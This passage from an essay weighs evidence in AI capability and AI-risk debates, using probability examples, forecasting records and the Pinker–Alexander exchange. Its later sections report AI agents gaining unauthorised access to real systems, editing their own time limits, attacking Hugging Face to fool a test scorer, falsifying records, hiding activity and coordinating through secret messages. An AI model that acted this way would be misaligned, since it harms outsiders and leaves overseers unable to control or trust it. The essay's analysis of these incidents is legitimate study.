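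Suppose the machine passes a second, unrelated test that Nadia held the same beliefs about. The likelihood ratio is again 14.3, and her probability that the machine has the trait rises to 67 percent. To keep denying that it has the trait, she would have to believe that both tests were unsound and that the machine passed both without the trait, which she would have expected only about once in 280 tries. A third unrelated pass would raise the probability to 97 percent.

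### Tests that share a flaw

Two tests of AI are usually related, though. Their designers may have taken questions from the same websites, which may also be in the AI's training data. If that makes one test unsound, it makes the other unsound too.

The value of a second pass then depends on how an unsound test behaves. Bovens and Hartmann treat it as a random device that gives a fresh answer each time. On that assumption, the probability of the trait after two passes is 31 percent. The second pass still adds some evidence, because a random device would probably have produced a fail by now, so Nadia becomes somewhat more confident that the tests are sound.

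Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty methods don't usually behave like this. An economist who runs the same calculation twice on misleading data gets the same misleading answer twice. Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, in which physicists measured neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, apparently travelling faster than light. Other scientists suspected a hidden bias in the equipment. Claveau thinks nobody would have been impressed if the team had got the same result again with the same equipment, since a hidden bias would have affected both results. A second team with its own detector could provide better evidence, even if it used the same beam of neutrinos. The bias turned out to be real, and the official explanation is a defect in OPERA's detector.

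If the tests of common sense share a fixed flaw of that kind, the second pass tells Nadia nothing.

| How the two tests are related | Probability of the trait after two passes |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 67% |
| Sound or unsound together, with random results if unsound | 31% |
| Sound or unsound together, with the same result every time | 12.6% |

Most real pairs of tests fall between the first row and the last. Claveau proposes a scale for this, and its midpoint for Nadia is about 35 percent, much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. So even a moderate suspicion that two tests share a flaw removes much of the evidence the second pass would otherwise add.

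Using a different test isn't always better than repeating the old one. If Nadia had given the test only a 20 percent chance of being sound, and thought that machines passed unsound tests only 10 percent of the time, then on Bovens and Hartmann's assumption two passes on the same test would be about twice as strong as passes on two unrelated tests, because she would have learned mainly that the test wasn't random. In Claveau's version with partly shared flaws, this happens only when people's trust in the tests is below 18 percent. But Claveau and Grenier later found, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, that more varied evidence can be weaker however reliable the sources are.

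"It's the same flaw again" can therefore be a good reply to a whole row of passed tests, but it takes almost no effort to say, so it is tempting even when it is false. Others can check the reply only if the skeptic says what the flaw is. They can then build a test without it, as researchers did when they filtered the giveaways out of the Winograd schemas.

### What a quiet outcome costs a warner

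Omar thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real. He also gives people's response to it a 50 percent chance of working, meaning that it would stop the harm if the danger were real. If the danger is real and the response fails, there is still a 20 percent chance that no harm occurs, through luck. In every other case, it is certain that no harm occurs. This time 1,000 imaginary cases are enough.

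| Is the danger real? | Does the response work? | Cases | Quiet outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 250 |
| Yes | No | 250 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 250 | 250 |
| No | No | 250 | 250 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 800 |

The danger is real in 300 of the 800 quiet cases, so Omar should lower his probability for it from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. The response works in 500 of the 800, so his confidence in the response should rise to 62.5 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, because a quiet outcome has a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 1 if it isn't.

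As with Nadia, the convenient explanation has become more probable. Omar can say that the precautions probably worked, in the sense that the response was good, but in half of those 500 cases there was no danger for it to stop. The response was good and the danger was real in only 250 of the 800 quiet cases, or 31 percent, so even someone with Omar's beliefs should think it more likely than not that the precautions prevented nothing.

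Omar's belief has changed much less after the quiet outcome than Nadia's did after the passed test, because he always thought a quiet outcome fairly likely, while she thought a pass very unlikely. But the changes add up, and after three quiet outcomes, with a separate response to each, his belief in the danger should be down to 18 percent.

If he credits the same response every time, such as a single safeguard that works either permanently or not at all, three quiet outcomes lower his estimate only to 33.5 percent, and no number of them can lower it below a third. This is the counterpart of the flaw that two tests share. One lasting cause can explain any number of quiet outcomes, so people who rely on it should have some other reason to believe in it.

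How hard the warner thinks the danger is to stop also matters. Bovens and Hartmann complain that calculations of this kind usually treat the core belief and the auxiliary assumption as independent, though in practice they are "often hopelessly interconnected". Omar's reasons for thinking a machine dangerous may well also be reasons for thinking that nobody can control it. Suppose he gives the response only a 10 percent chance of working if the danger is real. A quiet outcome then lowers his belief in the danger from 50 percent to 22 percent, instead of to 37.5 percent. A claim that the danger was prevented is therefore much harder to defend for warners who called the problem nearly hopeless, which may be one reason the most pessimistic of them tend to say that the danger is still ahead.

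### How people avoid paying

Nadia and Omar may both blame the auxiliary assumption, but each time they do, they have to become somewhat less confident in the core belief. Someone using an immunizing strategy never lowers their confidence in it.

If Nadia reasoned this way, she would respond to a pass by deciding that the test was certainly unsound. A machine passes an unsound test 30 percent of the time whether or not it has common sense, so the likelihood ratio would become 1 and her belief in the trait would stay at 1 percent. When somebody proposed another test, she would again be 80 percent confident that it was sound. If the machine failed that one, she would count the failure as good evidence against the trait, since by her numbers a fail is almost seven times as probable without the trait as with it. Failures would therefore lower her belief in the trait, but passes would never raise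 it.

Omar can do the same. After a quiet outcome, he says the response was bound to work, so a quiet outcome was certain either way. When the next danger comes up, he says the response could easily fail and everyone should be alarmed. After three rounds he is still at 50 percent, although he should be at 18 percent based on the numbers he states before each round.

Both are unreasonable because they choose the value of the auxiliary assumption after seeing one result and reset it before the next. Someone who says from the start that they distrust a test can fairly discount a pass, as long as they also discount a failure.

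Nadia may also learn something new about the test. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that scientists solve Duhem's problem this way, by testing the auxiliary assumption separately, and that dividing the blame by degrees of belief doesn't solve it. Gershman describes an example from the 1920s. The assistants of a physicist called Pettersson saw flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in a similar experiment. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. Bovens and Hartmann suggest a similar check for a method of dating ancient objects, by trying it on objects with dates carved into them.

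Researchers could check a test of common sense by trying it on a program that everybody agrees has none. If the program passes, the test is unsound, and Nadia's belief in the trait should go back to exactly 1 percent, because the machine has the trait in 6 of the 600 cases in which it passes an unsound test. If researchers somehow proved the test sound, she would have to accept that the machine has common sense. For Omar, proof that the response would have stopped the harm would restore his belief in the danger to 50 percent, and proof that it would have failed would lower it to 17 percent. In both cases, the core belief loses probability when the result comes in and can regain it later if an independent check supports the excuse. So Mayo's advice and the calculations fit together fairly well, despite their differences in principle.

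Will Petillo, who wrote part of the forum post *Memetic Judo #1*, lists the ozone layer as a case where the warning was true and people cooperated to avert the harm. This case is easier for people who warn of a danger, because scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica before governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Nobody has to infer the danger from the fact that the worst didn't happen.

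### Whether people pay in practice

Experiments suggest that people adjust the blame in a sensible direction, though not impartially. In one by Gershman and colleagues, people looked for gold by choosing between two mines. Some were told that a rich benefactor would occasionally put gold in the mine they chose, and others that a bandit would occasionally replace the contents with rocks. The players never knew when this happened. A player with a benefactor should learn more from rocks, which can only have come from the mine, and a player with a bandit should learn more from gold. The players shifted in those directions, but overall they still gave too much weight to good news.

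He also describes an experiment that resembles the problem of testing machines. Psychologists gave some people an IQ test with the answers printed at the bottom, so that they could check their work. These people scored higher than others, and they wrongly expected to score higher on a later test too. They took credit for a success that they should have attributed to the test. People can trust a bad test because they like the result as easily as they can reject a good test because they dislike it.

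Resistance to evidence is therefore a poor sign of bad faith. *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (2023) similarly suggests that supporters of different political parties may draw different lessons from the same evidence because they reasonably attribute it to different causes. A better sign is inconsistency among a person's beliefs. *Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) takes this approach to conspiracy theories and measures incoherence by how far a person's beliefs depart from the rules of probability.

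One objection is that anybody can make their beliefs look reasonable by choosing convenient numbers afterwards. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a similar complaint in 2013 about psychologists who model the mind with probabilities. Gershman answers that once a person's starting probabilities are known, the theory allows only one conclusion. Studies that measured these probabilities found that people use both their earlier beliefs and the new evidence but don't combine them exactly as the theory requires.

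Few people on either side of the debate have stated such numbers, and none of these experiments was about AI. To show that Nadia was resetting her assumptions, an accuser would need to know how much she trusted the test before the machine took it and what she said about the next test. As with goalpost moving, the accuser would also have to follow one person at a time because, as Barnett and colleagues point out, people who worry about AI safety share no standard argument.

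### Where the comparison breaks down

Disputes over machine intelligence are partly about what "intelligent" means. Two people can agree on every fact about Deep Blue, including how it chose its moves, and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. A warner, by contrast, predicts an event, and people who know the facts will seldom disagree about whether a disaster happened. A warner can still stretch a vague phrase such as "serious harm" to cover a minor incident.

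This gives the skeptic a way out that the calculation can't show. Nadia's numbers make sense only if "common sense" means the same thing before and after the test. If she responds to a pass by requiring more of common sense, she has switched to a different trait rather than blamed the test or changed her belief about the original one, and a likelihood ratio can't represent that switch.

A skeptic's explanation is also easier to test than a warner's. If Nadia suspects that the machine had seen the questions before, someone can write new ones and try again, often within days. Omar can sometimes test part of his claim, much as Chrysler did when it set its clocks forward, but he can't rerun a year of history without the precautions. It is therefore fair to expect more from skeptics here. A skeptic who blames a test but shows no interest in a better one has less excuse than a warner who can't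 prove that precautions prevented harm.

The warner's other explanation, that the danger is still ahead, has no counterpart in the skeptic's case, because the machine has already passed the test. Enthusiasts are in a comparable position when their machine keeps failing and they say that the next version will succeed.

"Not yet" can be reasonable, but quiet years still count as evidence against the warning. Suppose a warner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real and that, if it is, the disaster is equally likely to come in any of the next twenty years. After one quiet year, the probability that the danger is real should fall to just under 49 percent. After ten it should be a third, and after twenty it should be zero. A warner who restarts the twenty years every January and stays at 50 percent is resetting an assumption, just as Nadia did. If the warner tied the danger to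 a certain kind of machine from the beginning, quiet years count only once that machine exists.

Finally, AI can be dangerous without being "really" intelligent, so the AI effect doesn't by itself support risk skepticism. Whether it bears on risk depends on what a critic means by calling a test poor. Suppose a model gets excellent marks in a chemistry exam. If it memorised the answers, it may be useless to someone trying to make a new poison, which is a reason to worry less. But a critic who accepts that the model can do the chemistry, and denies only that it understands it, is making an objection like Searle's, which gives no reason to worry less.

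## Danger signs that are reinterpreted once they occur

When a danger sign that warners described does appear, risk skeptics have to explain it, just as warners have to explain why nothing bad has happened when outcomes are quiet. In September 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* that people would treat signs of danger as they had treated signs of intelligence, and would find each one boring once a real machine had produced it.

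### From intelligence to danger

Alexander began with two incidents. Sakana, a Japanese startup, had built an "AI scientist" that designs small experiments on a computer program, runs them and writes a paper about the results. The papers were bad. When the system couldn't finish a paper in the time allowed, it edited its own code to remove the time limit, and people said it had gone rogue.

The other incident involved OpenAI's model o1, also known as Strawberry. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file, but a mistake in their setup had put the file out of reach. The model got the file by entering a part of the testers' system that should have been closed to it. OpenAI called this benign, but said it also reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire the same things, such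 as resources and access. Alexander wasn't alarmed, because the testers had told a hacking AI to hack and had forgotten to tell it that their own system was off limits.

He then listed the milestones that people had once expected to show real intelligence, and the reasons why none of them convinced anyone.

| Milestone | What reached it, by Alexander's account | Why it convinced nobody |
|---|---|---|
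| Seeming human in conversation | Language models, already or very soon | People will decide that Turing's test was wrong |
| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue | It only searched |
| Solving Winograd schemas | One of the GPT models | It may have seen the answers, and nobody thinks pronouns are the essence of intellect |
| Making art and poetry | GPT-4 | It blends what humans have made |
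| Finding new proofs | AlphaGeometry | It handles one kind of problem, and hardly anyone wanted the proofs |
| Solving a hard scientific problem | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | It is "just mechanical" |
| Making someone fall in love with it | Companion chatbots | Young people are gullible |
| Saying unprompted that it is conscious | GPT models without the corporate filters | It is probably imitating humans |

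Alexander expected that when AI reached the next milestones, such as getting a paper into a real journal or designing a slightly better jet engine, everyone would call those meaningless too.

Some of the list is out of date, since AI systems have now proved results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Alexander also names nobody apart from Turing who set one of these criteria, a weakness the list shares with Krašovec's evidence about Go.

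Alexander offered three explanations for why nobody was convinced, and accepted all of them. Intelligence may be easier to fake than anyone expected, as ELIZA suggested. Human egos may be too fragile ever to credit a machine with intelligence. Or intelligence may consist entirely of parts, such as search and statistics, that look unintelligent once somebody understands them. Alexander tends to see any single advance as just a trick, but when he considers all the advances together, he tends to think people are culpably moving the goalposts. When he thinks about it as soberly as he can, he suspects that the last explanation is right.

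Alexander thought that danger was following the same course. In 2010 it was easy to say that a dangerous AI would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators had never programmed and didn't want, and edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of this. Chatbots made things up, Microsoft's Bing declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to break up his marriage, and Sakana's system removed its time limit. None of it seemed dangerous. Alexander could imagine a future in which everyone knows that AIs try to escape onto the internet and hide this from their programmers, but regards it as "just another problem for the cybersecurity people". He suggested that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He couldn't say this reaction was wrong, because nobody should live in fear of a chatbot that invents journal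 references, but he thought it made a red line very hard to draw.

The explanation Alexander favours for intelligence doesn't work for danger, though, because danger depends on what something may do to people, regardless of how it works inside. A flood is only water running downhill, but fully understanding this doesn't make anyone safer. So finding that an AI did something alarming for a dull reason isn't enough to dismiss it as a danger sign. A risk skeptic needs something closer to Alexander's first explanation, that a harmless system could easily have produced the same sign.

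### Why there may never be an agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier given a different reason to doubt that any single event would settle the argument. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent.

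Yudkowsky thinks people in this situation are mainly afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm. But when the alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all walk out without embarrassment. He argued that nothing will ever do this for AGI, because the warning signs are "always going to be arguable".

Yudkowsky had some evidence that experts had no signal in mind. At a conference, a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas.

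The same essay partly excuses capability skeptics. Nobody knows in advance how much thought a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought this was true of chess but much less so of Go, because AlphaGo's methods were more general than Deep Blue's.

Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, which are different from signs of danger. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses the term "warning shot" for events such as an AI trying to break out of a lab. But Yudkowsky's point about easy tasks should apply to warning shots too. The first AI to get out of a test environment will probably get out of a badly built one, as o1 did. We should expect early incidents to have mundane causes whether or not the warners are right about what comes later, so finding such a cause is weak evidence for either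 side.

### The break-ins of 2026

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. In September Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness for four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during such tests.

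Alexander's list of signs, published almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face, included hacking out of a test environment. He attributed the list to what people thought in 2010, without saying which people. The sign was supposed to show that an AI would do things its makers didn't want. The agents of 2026 did show that, but it is a much weaker claim than that AI will kill everyone.

A risk skeptic can be charged with moving the goalposts only if they had agreed beforehand that such a break-in would be sufficient proof of catastrophic danger, and few people make statements like that. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers in surveys what their personal fire alarm would be, so that somebody could follow up with them later.

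The economist Joshua Gans, an optimist, had argued against slowing AI down because of scenarios and said that people should wait for evidence and then really act. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) writes that he has read METR's analysis and thinks the time to act has come, much faster than he imagined. His rule was general, so he had to decide for himself whether this event satisfied it. But he applied it against his own side, which makes him a clear counterexample to the prediction that nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it.

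Yudkowsky's prediction did better, since people still disagree about what the incidents mean. That outcome was fairly likely anyway, because large groups of people rarely agree about anything. He also said that, before the end, people would never be able to talk about AGI being imminent without fear of looking stupid. This looks doubtful now that the head of Nvidia has announced that AGI is already here. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become blatant enough to weaken the taboo shortly before the end, so he could reply that this is happening now, though nobody can check that until later.

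### An ordinary security failure

The view that the incidents are a matter for cybersecurity is the closest match to the future Alexander imagined. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses another case, in which, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by writing to a public inbox. The government says there is no evidence that the agent saw anyone's health records.

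Korman thinks that weak security is the real danger and that people who warn about AI risk are making it worse. They imagine a superintelligence that can get past any security control. If they define it that way, security can't help, so they put all their hope in alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Korman thinks this draws attention away from the security failures that let agents escape.

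Korman is right that a definition can't show that such a machine is possible. But an incident can involve failures of both security and alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to both. Anthropic believes that the four break-ins wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which supports Korman. But internet access explains only how a model could reach outside systems, and whether it does harm there depends on the model itself.

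Anthropic's models behaved differently from one another after getting out. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model of about the same ability spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that they weren't, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. Its decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in replays that contained hints that the exercise didn't. Better security would have prevented all of these incidents, but weak security can't explain why one model was so much harder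 to stop than another.

The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, also points to ordinary risks. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he describes a public fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up, and he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense". But he takes agents more seriously than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He also worries about cybersecurity and product liability.

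The best-known people warning about AI risk don't rely on the motive Kaplan denies here. Yudkowsky and Soares predict deaths as a side effect, which requires no resentment.

### A badly built bridge

In September 2026, *Wired* interviewed a prominent critic of AI who complained about the idea that models "went rogue" and asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" In the passage, which Moskovitz (2026) shared on Mastodon, the critic argues that after a bridge collapses, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, not whether the bridge was ethical.

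This denies the motive but not the danger, since a bridge collapse can kill people without any motive. It also makes clear that a company is responsible for what it builds. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, makes a similar complaint about the word, but he is worried by the behaviour, including that of OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack reckless. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks, but that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030, which is consistent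 with what he told senators three years earlier.

The bridge is a good model for deciding who should pay, but not for working out how to prevent another accident. Engineers who investigate a collapse need to know what failed. With an agent, this includes what it was trying to do, meaning the purpose it stated in its written reasoning and then acted on, whether or not it has feelings. METR found that the main aim of OpenAI's agents in attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Guarding the answers better could have protected the company if the agents had attacked to steal them, but the problem METR found needs a different repair. Unlike a bridge, an agent can also conceal evidence. In around 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though only in what looked like small trials.

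Korman, Kaplan, Newport and Marcus all accept that AI agents can do serious harm. They reject the inference from such harm to human extinction, and the break-ins alone don't prove them wrong.

### When warners read too much into a sign

People who warn about AI risk can make the opposite mistake, by counting an incident as confirmation when a harmless system would have done the same thing. Sakana's time limit is an example. Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had examined the case in depth, explained that the system's coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. The program had run out of time, so the model removed the limit. The programmers had done nothing to stop the system from changing its own code. An AI that sought more resources would have removed the limit, but so would one that merely fixed whatever error it was shown. The likelihood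 ratio is therefore about one, and the incident is almost no evidence either way about whether the system sought resources.

Alexander saw through that story, but his own list of danger signs is similarly generous. He counts a chatbot's made-up facts as lies told to achieve a goal, namely high scores from human raters. He has some reason to, since he says that researchers who isolate the concept of honesty inside a model find that it "knows" it is lying. But someone who worried in 2010 about AIs that lie was presumably thinking of an AI that deceives people to get something they would otherwise refuse to give it. Made-up facts fit that warning only if it is stretched, so they do little to confirm it.

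The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, but people misread that as well. The first explanation, as in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR report's investigators, believed this too, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she lists it among five things she had very wrong when she started.

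By then the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they thought the scorer would check how they had got the answer, so hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up any such check, so the answers would have passed.

The attack doesn't look much like a plan to take over the world. In the cases METR saw, even the agents that tried to falsify their records said they did so to fool the scorer, and never mentioned fooling humans. But METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of those active on their shared message board at the time joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help one another. The corrected account is weaker evidence that the agents were after power and stronger evidence that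 agents will harm outsiders for a test score.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had considered possible. Some of it had been predicted, but people who expect no catastrophe could also have predicted the cheating, as they could with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. The cooperation among hundreds of separate agents is more striking, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles what some theorists had expected of intelligent agents that reason alike. Yet Cotra, who takes the possibility of an AI takeover very seriously, was surprised by the scale of the attack, the secret messages, the agents' willingness to help one another and their tampering with records. She would have been less surprised if her general view had made these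 details likely.

Cotra also writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She acknowledges that this is a feeling, but a percentage implies a scale, and nobody has one for this. An important part of any such scale would be how much harm the agents were willing to do, and METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

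Vivid language can make an incident look like stronger confirmation than it is. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, describes three secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI, but gives a mundane cause. OpenAI had trained a model to keep trying even when a task feels impossible, and then accidentally gave it impossible tasks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, also use the image of civilizations and write that the agents took "self-sacrificial action". METR calls the same behaviour "self-risking experiments", because an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. Some of these agents did end their own runs early. Both phrases fit the facts, but "self-sacrificial" invites readers to picture the agents as living creatures that can die.

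The cause is still not reassuring, because companies will probably keep setting impossible tasks by accident, and Patel himself thinks a highly persistent model will "of course" try to hack its way out when it gets one.

Results from artificial tests need careful interpretation. Anthropic built simulations of its incidents, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A warner who quoted the second figure as the rate at which the newer models attack strangers could be overstating the danger. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, those two models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they may still act safely in real settings.

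Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it wasn't. In July Anthropic believed it, and described the incidents as "closer to operational failures". In September the company withdrew that description and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. One reason was that other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the episode. The new reading is less flattering to Anthropic, which makes it easier to trust. It is also limited, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in these incidents and no attempt to hide anything.

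An artificial test can still do real harm. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Nobody should expect the same rate in ordinary conversations, where users haven't asked the model to hack anything, but a risk skeptic can't dismiss what happened in those nine runs as fictional.

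## Forecasts by skeptics and warners, and how each side treated its misses

People can argue for years about what a passed test or a danger sign means, mostly because hardly anyone said beforehand what it would mean. A dated forecast avoids much of this trouble because the forecaster has to choose the criterion before the result is known and can't keep saying "not yet" after the date passes. If the forecaster also gives a probability, others can work out how much the result should change anyone's mind.

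A single miss proves little, since about one in ten events that a good forecaster calls 10 percent likely should happen. The forecaster's response is often more revealing. They can concede the miss, narrow the claim to something still true, dispute whether events met the criterion, or stop mentioning the forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first to be resolved. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

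| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better only if the questions were unrelated. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have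 missed all of them. The true combined ratio is therefore much closer to the ratio for a single question.

Skeptical forecasts did better on green technology, where the superforecasters were closer than the experts but still far too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

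The superforecasters' doubts about new technology helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. The AI results don't directly support warnings about AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions, such as future benchmark scores, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute prominently reports that the forecasters underestimated AI, but it gives results by group, so readers can't tell which individuals conceded anything. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. Naming a judge avoids having to define AGI, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress.

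### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker have kept track of each other, which makes them useful examples of how individuals treat their misses. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker, a risk skeptic who calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous, to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), because he thinks formal debates reward clever put-downs. He added that bets ought to be over "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion".

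In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander accuses Pinker of making such predictions and getting them wrong. He writes that at each new version of GPT, Pinker seems to have found it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent, citing statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

The 2019 statement dates from around the time of GPT-2. Alexander describes it as the start of Pinker's predictions that AI would stop improving. It is the hardest of the three to check because Alexander reproduces it as an image and doesn't link to the original.

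The 2022 statement came out of an argument over mistakes that Gary Marcus had found in early language models. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right, and says that Pinker guessed they wouldn't.

Pinker's original essay appears in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pinker asks whether every larger GPT will avoid the blunders of the one before, and answers "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He argues that these systems have no model of the world, and that enormous amounts of training text can at best compensate for this.

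GPT-4 could add up the trophies, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Pinker therefore thought the wrong outcome more likely, but he expressed only doubt. If "I doubt it" means a chance of about 30 percent, his error was no larger than that of a weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a day when it rains. These results count more against his reason than against his forecast, because it is hard to see how a system crippled by the lack of a world model could achieve them. He could answer that later models have acquired one, but that would mean the lack was not a lasting obstacle.

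The same essay contains the best defence of his record. Pinker wrote that even if later models avoided the blunders, this would show neither that human language works like GPT nor that AGI was near. He also denied that the case made by Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis depended on any particular example. He saw the examples as scientific probes of how the human mind works, and expected researchers to keep inventing better ones. He hadn't offered the trophies as a sufficient test of anything, so he didn't move the goalposts when a machine passed.

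Pinker counted GPT-3's failures of common sense as evidence that people don't think the way it does, so he has to let later successes count somewhat in the other direction. He can do that and still hold his view, because he had other evidence. For example, GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of text, whereas children speak quite well after three years.

Another of his 2022 claims was soon outdated. He wrote that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off how well it could imitate one, and said this was because it couldn't represent intentions. Eight months later, in a short interview, he suggested that a language model might draft a will or a divorce agreement as well as an expensive lawyer. He didn't mention his earlier explanation, though few people would in an interview that short.

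The third statement also comes from that interview, Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). Alexander quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially" and leaves out the rest of the sentence, "but it will improve." The omitted words contradict Alexander's charge that Pinker thought AI had stopped getting better.

Alexander has a stronger case on the half he did quote. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. That is exponential growth, although Pinker never said which measure he meant.

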